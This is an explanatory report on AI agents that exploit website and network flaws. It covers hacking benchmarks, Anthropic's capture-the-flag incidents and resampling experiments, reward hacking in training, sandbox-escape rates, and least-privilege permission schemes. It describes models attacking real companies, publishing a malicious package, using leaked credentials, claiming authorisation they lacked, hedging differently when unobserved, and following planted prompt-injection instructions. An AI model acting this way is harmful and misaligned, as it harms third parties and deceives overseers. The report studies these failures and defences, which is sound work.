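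By February 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company tested the model on 34 of the 40 targets without giving it the source code or a description of the flaw, so the model had to probe each application as an outside visitor would. The score is the success rate on single attempts, averaged over three runs. GPT-5.2-Codex had already reached 87%. OpenAI reported that the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex in the same set-up.

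Agents improved a great deal in those eleven months, but the 90% figure doesn't measure the share of a website's flaws that an agent would find. Every target contains a critical flaw, and OpenAI's security experts consider the flaws relatively straightforward. The flaws are also public, so a model may have read about some of them in training. *CyberEvolver* reports that later reviewers found problems with the benchmark's original evaluation design. The benchmark's creators fixed these in version 2, but OpenAI used version 1.

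### The newest results on web applications

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues published a harder test with 110 flaws in 15 real applications, including WordPress and the online shop system PrestaShop. Eighteen of the flaws were previously undisclosed, and the researchers planted another 36. In the basic version, the agent received only the application's address and had to find as many flaws as it could within 150 steps.

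The best agent, which ran GPT-5.5, found 16.1% of the flaws per attempt on average. Agents running the other five models averaged between 3% and 15%. Over three attempts, the GPT-5.5 agent found 31 different flaws, or 28%. With hints about the flaws, its average per attempt rose to 33%.

Agents missed most flaws because they never reached them. They tended to stay on surface pages and common addresses, and missed the parts of an application that appear only after several actions. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away.

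This difference in searching helps explain why the scores are so far below 90%. An agent succeeds on a CVE-Bench target by exploiting one severe flaw, whereas Liu and colleagues counted how many of each application's roughly seven listed flaws the agent found. Their score also leaves out real flaws that weren't on the list. For example, one agent found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows, that could let an attacker write files where they don't belong.

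Yang and Hu's October 2026 study tests newer agents on a narrower skill. The researchers played a malicious user who already knew how to exploit each of 44 known flaws and asked an agent to do it. They tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, and Grok Build with Grok 4.7. Although the agents could reach each application only through a set of permitted operations, they each carried out 38 to 40 of the 44 attacks, including 14 of the 15 that exploited access rules or business logic. Claude Code carried out 42 when the researchers permitted more of each application's operations.

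In one case, an application had a flaw that let customers get a refund without returning the goods. The researchers asked the agent only for the last step, which fails by itself, so the agent first looked up the order and opened a return. A customer might normally use each of these operations. The ability to complete multi-step errands also makes an agent good at this kind of attack.

There are no scores for these newer models on Liu and colleagues' test, but they would probably do better than GPT-5.5 did. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes an evaluation it carried out with OpenAI on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group. The targets included a database system, a browser component and a mobile phone, so the scores don't directly measure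 how well the models find flaws in websites.

### An attack on a simulated company network

A flaw in a website can also give an attacker a way into the network behind it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether the model that broke into the university's analysis tool could also take over a whole network. The institute built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to full control, and estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

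Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The institute says that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders or common security software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. ASD found this somewhat reassuring, though it is less so for businesses that don't monitor their networks. It advised Australian organisations that existing defences, properly implemented, still slow such attacks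 down.

Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to around 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). But by May 2026 the UK institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable at finding vulnerabilities, according to Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). GPT-5.5 was generally available, though OpenAI had put strict guardrails on the public version. Cheap open-weight models are harder to restrict, and ASD says researchers have used them to reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding flaws.

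### From test targets to ordinary websites

The testers told the agents to find flaws or carry out attacks. Users don't give such instructions when they want an agent to book a class or look up a figure, and the tests differ from these ordinary tasks in other ways too.

| Test | What the agent received | Best result | Main difference from an errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duarte and colleagues | Source code and directions for checking each route | 19 of 30 flaws | Visitors can't normally read the source code |
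| CVE-Bench, as run by OpenAI | A general goal and access to the application | 90% | Every target has a critical flaw |
| Liu and colleagues | The application's address and a set of attack tools | 16.1% of flaws per attempt | The agent has no other work to do |
| Yang and Hu | The attack, or the harm it should cause | 42 of 44 attacks | The user is malicious |
| AI Security Institute | Network access and an instruction to attack | 3 of 10 complete takeovers | The goal is to take over a network |

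The best agent in Liu and colleagues' test missed most of the flaws, even with attack tools and orders to use them. An agent that is trying to book a class isn't searching for flaws, so it should find a much smaller share. The tests therefore don't support the conclusion that security expert Bruce Schneier drew from the gym case, that AIs will find and exploit any vulnerability in anything.

However, a user's errand can take an agent straight to serious flaws. Liu and colleagues' agents started from the front page, and many never got deep enough into the application. An agent asked to book a class often starts inside a logged-in account and goes directly to the part of the site that creates and cancels bookings, where a missing authorisation check does the most harm. The errand therefore works as an accidental hint. In the test, telling agents which addresses were vulnerable raised their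 success rates by up to 22 percentage points. Nobody has measured how much an errand helps.

Many small commercial websites may also be weaker than the test targets. The applications in Duarte and colleagues' benchmark are open-source projects, so outsiders can read their code and report flaws. They have a median of 8,500 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like. A booking system that one company sells to a few hundred gyms gets much less scrutiny. One reader of Schneier's blog described a family friend with no software background who is building a website to manage holiday rentals, and predicted that many more home-made sites would follow.

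That is only an anecdote, and the contrast is not complete, because many small businesses use the same common software as the benchmarks. For example, a quarter of Yang and Hu's 44 flaws were in WordPress plugins. But none of these benchmarks includes a representative sample of small commercial sites, so we can only guess how large the difference is.

A website's owner also has to deal with more than one agent. Of the 31 flaws GPT-5.5 found across three attempts, only 17 turned up in more than one attempt, so different attempts found different flaws. If the booking process has a flaw, each agent that tries to make a booking could run into it.

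## Why does an agent exploit a flaw instead of stopping?

An agent that finds a flaw doesn't have to use it. The Medicare model, for example, could have replied that it couldn't find the figure. There are four main explanations for why agents carry on. The user's request may leave the limits unstated. Training may have rewarded the model for getting round obstacles. The model's reasoning may be biased towards continuing what it has started. Or the model may be wrong about its situation and take, say, a real website for a simulation. Several of these can apply to one case, but they call for different remedies. Clearer instructions can supply a missing limit, but they may not overcome a habit learned in training.

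### Limits that the request leaves out

ASD treats the gym case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user meant. It warns that ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries can increase the risk.

Andrew's question about the waitlist was ambiguous, since he could have meant it as a request for information or a request to move him up. He also didn't say that other people's places were off limits, but few users would think to. A friend who had offered to book the class would know not to cancel a stranger's place. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* points out that a model trained to pursue a goal doesn't automatically inherit human judgement about acceptable means. The vague request allowed the agent to overreach, but it doesn't explain why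 the agent preferred cancelling a stranger's place to giving a harmless answer.

Telling an agent what it may not do makes it less likely to exploit a flaw, but doesn't always stop it. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (the company's report on its tests of the model), describes how often the model cheated on coding problems it could not solve honestly. It cheated 37.5% of the time with no special instructions and 20% of the time when the prompt discouraged cheating.

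### Four security exercises that reached real companies

The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are the most useful evidence for telling the explanations apart, because the researchers could re-run the models and change one thing at a time. Each model was given a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a target machine and find a piece of secret text, the flag, that the tester had hidden there. The security company Irregular, which later assessed GPT-6 Astra, built all four exercises, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

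Besides wrongly telling the models that they had no internet access, the prompts didn't say which systems they were allowed to attack. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking requests. Anthropic described the results in a report in September 2026:

- Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target without finding the flag. It then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account.
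- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target on the internet, decided that the internet was a replica, and broke into another organisation's system. It stopped after it recognised a real company's name.
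- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its own target offline. It tried eight times to end the exercise, but the command didn't work. It then broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

Three of the four models left their exercises only after getting stuck. That resembles the Medicare and university cases, but these models had orders to break into something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked for an attack. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what makes a model continue or stop than of how often a booking agent would do the same.

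### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mainly blamed the test set-up. It was published on 30 July, before the company had found the Opus 4.6 case, and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the program that runs the model. On this account, the models attacked real companies because the prompts had misled them. A model told that it has no internet access may reasonably assume that any system it reaches is part of the exercise.

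The models' written reasoning seemed to support this. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The research model's behaviour was also reassuring, since it had stopped on its own once it realised that its target was real.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have relied on Claude's stated beliefs to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. The first account had never fit Opus 4.7 well, because that model's reasoning described its target as a real website. Closer study then weakened the account for the other two models.

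The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of them to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised the same kind of evidence as real about 1% of the time. Some of this gap is reasonable, because the copies hadn't read the prompt's false assurance and were asked directly about a question the original model often ignored. But the original also explicitly attributed 72% of the results to the simulation, including strong evidence against it. For instance, when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

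Mythos 5's answers also depended on who would read them. The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked whether its actions might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers when the researchers promised that its operators wouldn't see the reply. When it conceded some risk and was asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the concession. It stopped or scaled back in only 7% of those cases. Tools for reading the model's internal activity provided some evidence of doubts that it hadn't written down, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive on their own.

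The research model's decision to stop was partly luck. When the researchers re-ran it from the moment it recognised the company's name, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been sealed off from the internet as intended. The open connection explains how the models reached real companies, but it does much less to explain why they kept going once they had the evidence. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine the incidents, which is useful because the company was investigating its own product.

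### Re-running a model with edited evidence

The 5.5% figure comes from a method called resampling. The researchers cut off the transcript of an incident at a chosen point and may edit the last part, for example by adding a line to a server's reply. The model continues from there many times, and another AI model classifies what it does. If the model attacks less often with the edit than without it, the edit probably caused the drop, because everything before it was the same. In longer re-runs, a Claude model simulates the outside computers, so the experiment doesn't attack anyone.

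The researchers tested how Opus 4.7 responded to evidence that the company was real and to evidence that access was prohibited. With the transcript unchanged, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of re-runs. Adding a record that the company's web address had belonged to an established business for years made almost no difference (67%), which isn't surprising because the model had already identified the company as real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions only read information. A firm message from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero.

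Opus 4.7 responded well to clues about permission, but it hardly ever looked for them. Only 1.5% of re-runs contained reasoning that questioned who owned the system or whether the attack was authorised. When the researchers asked the model whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that nobody had.

The agent wrongly treated a system as a permitted target because it could reach that system from the exercise network. An agent on an errand could similarly treat a request as allowed because the server accepts it. Nobody has run the same experiment on a booking site, but the result suggests that a clear refusal from a website could deter some agents even when the site's software has a flaw.

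Mythos 5 was harder to deter. The researchers re-ran it from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. The share of re-runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

This is the best evidence that the false belief alone doesn't explain the attacks. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, making it doubt this should have reduced the attacks. A careful person would hold back if a target might be real, but Mythos 5 needed something close to certainty. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of re-runs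 it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

The research model's beliefs mattered more. Replacing the real company's name with an invented one reduced how often the model backed off from 5.5% to zero. When the researchers inserted a statement that the situation was real into its reasoning, it backed off every time. The false belief that the situation wasn't real seems to explain much of this model's behaviour, but the model had formed that belief by reading the evidence in a biased way. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of its observations to be signs of a real internet, while the original had judged only 31% that way.

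### Instructions that fade as the agent works

Another resampling experiment tested whether Mythos 5 continued because it had already started. The researchers inserted a reminder, phrased as a user's message, that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model should not interact with any others. They varied the number of model turns between the reminder and the point from which they re-ran the model.

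| Turns since the reminder | Re-runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research model incidents. Three turns of its own work were enough to make the model break the instruction more than half the time, even though the wording had not changed and the model could still read it.

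Users usually state their limits at the start of an errand, and dozens of clicks may follow. If ordinary instructions lost their effect this quickly, an agent could easily have stopped following "don't cancel anything" by the time it found a class full. But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers inserted the reminder into a transcript that already contained much harmful activity. Anthropic acknowledges that a model in such a re-run may partly be continuing the transcript's pattern.

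The wording of the instruction may also matter. After the incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advised testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that discovers it does have access can dismiss the second sentence as a mistake, but the first still applies.

### Tasks that the agent cannot finish

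Anthropic's October report describes most of its website cases as persistence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In these cases, the model can't finish the task as given, so it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Mythos Preview did this when the university's tool failed.

The capture-the-flag incidents suggest that some models would stop if stopping were easier. In one experiment, the researchers told the research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible and it gave a valid reason. Shortly after losing its target, the model took this option every time. But after it had spent a long time considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times before or while attacking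 someone's machine.

In an ordinary errand, however, an agent can nearly always stop by replying without another tool call. The gym agent could have replied that the class was full, so the lack of a working way to stop can't explain why it continued. A tendency to avoid finishing without a result might explain it, and a model would most likely acquire that tendency in training.

### What training rewards

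Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks in practice environments, a grader scores the results, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. If the model earns a high score by cheating, which is called reward hacking, training makes it more likely to cheat again. In some tasks, a fault in the environment leaves no honest way to succeed, so the model can earn the reward only by cheating.

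To see what models can learn from such tasks, Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed environments from its own collection. It then placed the model in a simplified simulation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The task had no honest solution, and Anthropic told the model that exploiting an unrelated vulnerability would not count. The specially trained model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary Claude models that Anthropic tested never did. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an earlier experiment in which a model that learned to cheat at programming also went on to misbehave in ways that nobody had taught it.

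These experiments show that flawed training can make a model much more willing to break into things. It is less clear whether it had this effect on the released models, but they encountered some of the same flaws in training. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. It later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the warnings.

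In practice tasks where Mythos 5 operated mock websites and applications, it sometimes guessed large numbers of passwords, reset other accounts' passwords or bypassed logins when the intended solution was unavailable. In one task it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox, which was true, so nobody lost any money. This behaviour appeared in only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. But a model that practises on mock websites may learn to assume that an unfamiliar website is also a mock, and Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume this when they are unsure.

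Other evidence suggests that training did not simply teach the models to make excuses. Anthropic searched its training records for mild forms of biased reasoning, where a model recognises a rule and then argues its way around it. In the most common form, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check whether it had followed the rule. If training had rewarded such arguments, they should have become more frequent. For Mythos 5, they fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late, and for the other models they fell or stayed roughly level. Anthropic found no single root cause for the behaviour.

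Anthropic's own choices about Mythos 5 may have contributed to this behavior. The company had some early training environments that taught a model to stop at a legitimate obstacle by rewarding it only if it accepted failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and another without them. The version without them also lost reward for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it even though it scored slightly worse on alignment tests.

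Anthropic now calls the removal of those environments a mistake. In a later experiment, it went back to a point midway through Mythos 5's training and continued with more environments of this kind. The model's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. Training can therefore reduce the problem, whatever caused it.

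A developer might end up with an agent that doesn't stop because users often want persistence. An agent that asks before cancelling a yoga class may strike one user as careful and another as tiresome, and an agent that gives up at the first error isn't worth paying for. Axios mentions that Claude went through 650 failed ideas on the way to a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematics problem. Failed attempts in mathematics don't harm strangers, but an agent on someone else's website has to learn which obstacles it may try to overcome, and much of its training may not have covered this. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that in October, Anthropic was removing or fixing environments that rewarded working around tool restrictions, and extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer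 use.

### Do newer models refuse?

Steinberger responded to the gym story by saying that the latest models would usually reject such behaviour. His claim can now be compared with several measurements, although none involves a booking site.

To replicate the security incidents, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In a second set of tests, Anthropic gave the models ordinary software work, including data engineering and running servers, that they could not complete without crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported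 newer results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Anthropic had placed credentials and files outside the sandbox and measured how often each model used them.

| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Tried to escape during software work | Used items outside the weakened sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | Not reported |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | Not reported |
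| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Not reported |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | Not reported |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | Not reported |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | Not reported |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Not reported | Not reported | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | Not reported | Not reported | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Not reported | Not reported | 3.1% |

The two sandbox columns support Steinberger. Apart from Mythos 5, the models tried to escape less often with each generation, and the rate fell sharply from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The software tasks also resemble ordinary errands more than a hacking exercise does. The results show that models can overstep when nobody has asked for an attack, and that they can improve.

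The results of the security exercise are less encouraging. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5, but worse than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 looks unusually bad, and the rest of the series shows no steady improvement. The percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an AI auditor adjusted the scenario as it went along and tried to draw out bad behaviour.

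A model can also hold back in one situation and go ahead in another. When Anthropic placed Opus 5 at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package, Opus 5 held back every time. At the point where the research model had begun to attack its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost always went ahead, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent across all three incidents, holding back in roughly 75% to 85% of re-runs.

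The scores in the table are less consistent. Mythos 5.1 tried to escape in 0% of September's software tasks, but it used items outside the weakened sandbox in 21% of November's scenarios. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests had different tasks and counted different actions. But someone who saw only the September result could have thought the problem was solved. Mythos 5.2's 3.1% could be just as misleading, since a different test might produce a much higher rate.

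The 3.1% figure may be too low, because a model might behave better when it suspects it is being tested. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

An agent might also behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In Anthropic's security exercise, every model that caused severe harm had first correctly described its simulated surroundings, or the people in them, as fake. If agents recognise real websites as real, they should behave better there than in tests. But they could still cause harm if they sometimes mistake a real website for a test, as Mythos 5 did. Hsu and Arnesen found that six models behaved worse in evaluations than in real use, which gives some reason for optimism, but their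 finding did not cover Mythos 5.2.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another summary from the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single replies from the model). But an errand can take many replies. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each workaround fell in a different errand, about 1% of errands with 100 replies would include one. The true share could be lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit, or higher, because the monitoring may have missed some cases. Even at 0.1%, one errand in a thousand would include a workaround, which is a lot for a booking system that serves hundreds of gyms.

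## How can an agent be given only the permissions its task needs?

An agent that oversteps can do only what its permissions and the systems it reaches allow, so one defence is to give it fewer permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) listed this idea, called least privilege, among eight principles for designing secure systems. Following it limits the damage that an accident or a break-in can do.

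### From roles to tasks

Organisations have seldom followed the principle of least privilege closely with their staff. An employee's work changes from hour to hour, and no administrator has time to grant permissions for each job and withdraw them afterwards, so organisations settled for role-based access control. An administrator decides which permissions an accountant, for example, might ever need, and every accountant holds all of them all the time. Much of this access goes unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

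Many companies now set up permissions for AI agents as they do for employees. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that they no longer need to, because an agent's task arrives as text. A program can read the task before work begins and predict which permissions it needs, which isn't possible when an employee is given tasks in conversation.

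Unneeded permissions are also riskier with an agent than with a person. A bookkeeper who can open the customer database but has no reason to will usually leave it alone, but an agent that meets an obstacle may try whatever it can reach, as Opus 4.7 did when it treated a company it could reach as a permitted target.

### What a broad token allows

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. The user logs the assistant in with an older type of access token that covers everything in the user's repositories (projects). The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can open. To summarize the open issues (reported problems) in one repository, it needs just two read-only tools in that repository.

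In one reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task may be to fix a program that no longer builds, which requires permission to change code, and the one after that may involve another repository. Because these tasks need different permissions, many users choose a broad token and leave it in place.

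### What to narrow before the work begins

A developer can start by limiting the tools the model sees. For the summary, the program around the model could list the two reading tools and leave out the other 38 or so. This prevents many mistakes, but it doesn't reduce what the token allows. An agent that has both the token and a command line can still make the requests that the omitted tools would have made. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that they let developers choose which tools to offer but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorised.

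Limiting the agent's credential is safer than limiting its tools because the credential's limits apply whichever tool the agent uses. A credential can be limited to certain actions, such as reading, and to certain data, such as one repository. The agent can also have its own account, which the owner can restrict without changing the user's account.

Credentials can also be limited in time. GitHub already offers tokens for apps that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose that more powerful permissions expire sooner. In their example, an agent may hold read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20. An agent fixing a build would first ask only for read access, then for write access once it had found the fault, and would give up both when it finished. In their simulation, it holds write access for 6 minutes,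 compared with 20 for an agent that asks for everything at the start. The simulation contained no AI model, so it did not test whether agents would behave this way.

Time limits matter because an agent that makes only authorised requests can still be over-privileged if it keeps a permission long after it last needed it. *CreepScope* (2026) treats authorised use and over-privilege as separate properties, and measures the authority that agents leave exposed after use.

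An agent may also hand parts of its work to sub-agents, which are other AI models that it starts and instructs. Surapani and colleagues point out that sub-agents can have their own memories and credentials, so authority can drift with each handover. The usual remedy is to let an agent pass on some or all of its own permissions but never more. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this to coding agents. The program limits the permissions for the whole task before the agent has read any code or tool output, so instructions hidden there can't raise the limit. When the agent starts a sub-agent, it must name the subtask and the permissions it wants to hand over, which must be within that limit.

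Permissions can also come with software that users add. Many agents accept skills, which are packages of instructions for a particular kind of job. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published skills and confirmed that 6,590 of them, almost one in ten, were over-privileged.

### Computing the smallest set from a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a system that works out the permissions for a task mechanically. It relies on OAuth scopes, the labels on a delegated token that determine which methods it can be used for. A method is a single operation in a service's API, such as deleting an event from a calendar. The system works as follows:

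1. It takes the list of methods that each scope allows from the service's public documentation.
2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If scope B allows everything that scope A allows and more, B goes above A.
3. The agent submits a plan, which lists the tool calls it intends to make.
4. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows.
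5. The user approves or refuses any scopes that the agent doesn't already have, and can approve them once, for the session or permanently.
6. The agent receives a session token for the approved scopes. The system keeps the user's real credentials and attaches them only to calls that those scopes cover.

The fourth step is a standard optimisation problem. Let x(v) be 1 if the agent gets scope v and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises the sum of cost(v) × x(v) over all scopes, on the condition that for every call in the plan, the agent gets at least one scope that allows it.

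Suppose a user wants an agent to add a gym class to their calendar if the evening is free. The plan has two calls, one to read events and one to create an event, and this imaginary calendar service offers three scopes:

| Scope | Methods it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| View calendar | Read events, read settings | 2 |
| Manage events | Read events, create events, delete events | 3 |
| Full control | All of the above, and share the calendar | 5 |

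The solver chooses "Manage events" alone, with a weight of 3, because it covers both the read and create calls. Choosing the lowest-weight scope for each call separately would add "View calendar", which would raise the total weight to 5 and let the agent read the settings unnecessarily. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

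The "Manage events" permission also lets the agent delete events, which the task doesn't require, but the service offers no narrower permission. Slack's standard permission for sending a message lets the agent message anyone in the workspace. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stricter version of their system could read the recipient from the plan and allow messages only to that person, but it would have to ask the user more questions.

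The researchers tested the system on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with requests written by an AI model. For comparison, they gave other models the same plans and lists of scopes and asked them to choose the smallest permissions. Commercial models, such as GPT-5, found the best answer 70–83% of the time, and open-weight models 20–34%. On requests that involved several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed an average of 1.12 times as many methods as the solver's, and the open-weight Qwen 3's allowed 2.19 times as many. The solver and its checks added only 1–6% to the time a task took.

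Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to examine the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector only offered features for reading email, but it requested permissions that also covered changing and deleting it. Those permissions allowed 50 methods, when 32 would have been enough. These settings date from 2025 and the companies may have changed them since, but they show that even large developers request unnecessary permissions.

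The main weakness is that the solver accepts the agent's plan. If an agent plans to cancel a stranger's booking, the solver will find the smallest permission for cancelling bookings, and the user has to notice that something is wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, an email contains a planted instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. The user, who only wanted a reply, then sees a request for full access to Gmail, which is a useful warning if they read it.

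You can also find the smallest set of permissions by trial and error. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the permissions that a coding project's instructions request, removes one, and runs the task again in a sandbox. If the resulting program still passes its tests, the permission was unnecessary for that task. This avoids having to trust a plan, but it needs a task that can be repeated safely and checked automatically. It would not suit booking a class, for example, because each trial could make another booking.

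### Predicting permissions from the task's wording

Noyan's system uses the task description to decide on permissions before the agent plans anything. It grants a permission only if the permission passes three checks. The first is against the maximum set of permissions for the user's department, which works like an ordinary role. The second uses a classifier, a small AI model that predicts which of fifteen permissions the task needs. The third is against a list of forbidden combinations.

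The tests used 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100. Each permission scored one to three points for how dangerous it was, and an agent with all fifteen had an exposure of 31 points. The department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of this exposure. Adding the classifier raised the figure to 84.4%.

Few companies would give every agent all fifteen permissions, so that starting point makes both figures look better. But the classifier also removed 78.3% of the exposure that the department ceilings had left. Afterward, the average task kept fewer than 5 of the 31 points, of which only about half a point was unnecessary. That small remainder is strong support for setting permissions by task.

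But the system also cut permissions that tasks needed, with about a fifth of tasks losing at least one. Before the tests, Noyan had decided that a usable system should do this to fewer than 10% of tasks, and that on average at least 90% of the permissions it granted should be necessary. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Noyan tried as an alternative classifier, came closer to meeting the first, with 11% of tasks losing a needed permission. However, it gave 42% of tasks at least one permission they didn't need, compared with 23% for the small model at the same settings.

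Wrongly refusing an agent a permission may lead it to overreach, since many of the known cases of overreach began when an agent couldn't finish its task. Noyan's test compared lists of permissions and didn't run any agents, so it can't show whether an agent would stop, ask for help or look for a way round the refusal. A cautious deployment would make it easy for agents to ask for permissions they lack.

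The classifier has 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and took about fourteen minutes to train. A company could therefore run one cheaply on its own computers. But the classifier relies on the task description, so if an attacker can slip text into that description, the classifier may grant the permissions the attacker wants.

### When there is no single smallest set

MiniScope's solver returns one set of permissions, but several may be equally defensible. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) defines a set of permissions as sufficient if it allows every operation the task requires. A sufficient set is minimal if no other sufficient set allows only part of what it allows. A task can have two minimal sets, each of which allows something the other doesn't.

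For example, an agent at a fitness studio might need only to read the timetable. The studio's software offers two permissions that allow this. "Front desk" also allows cancelling bookings, and "reports" also allows reading members' addresses and payments. Neither permission contains the other, so the studio has to decide which risk it prefers. "Front desk" allows fewer operations, but the agent could wrongly cancel bookings. With "reports", the agent can't change anything, but private information is exposed to it.

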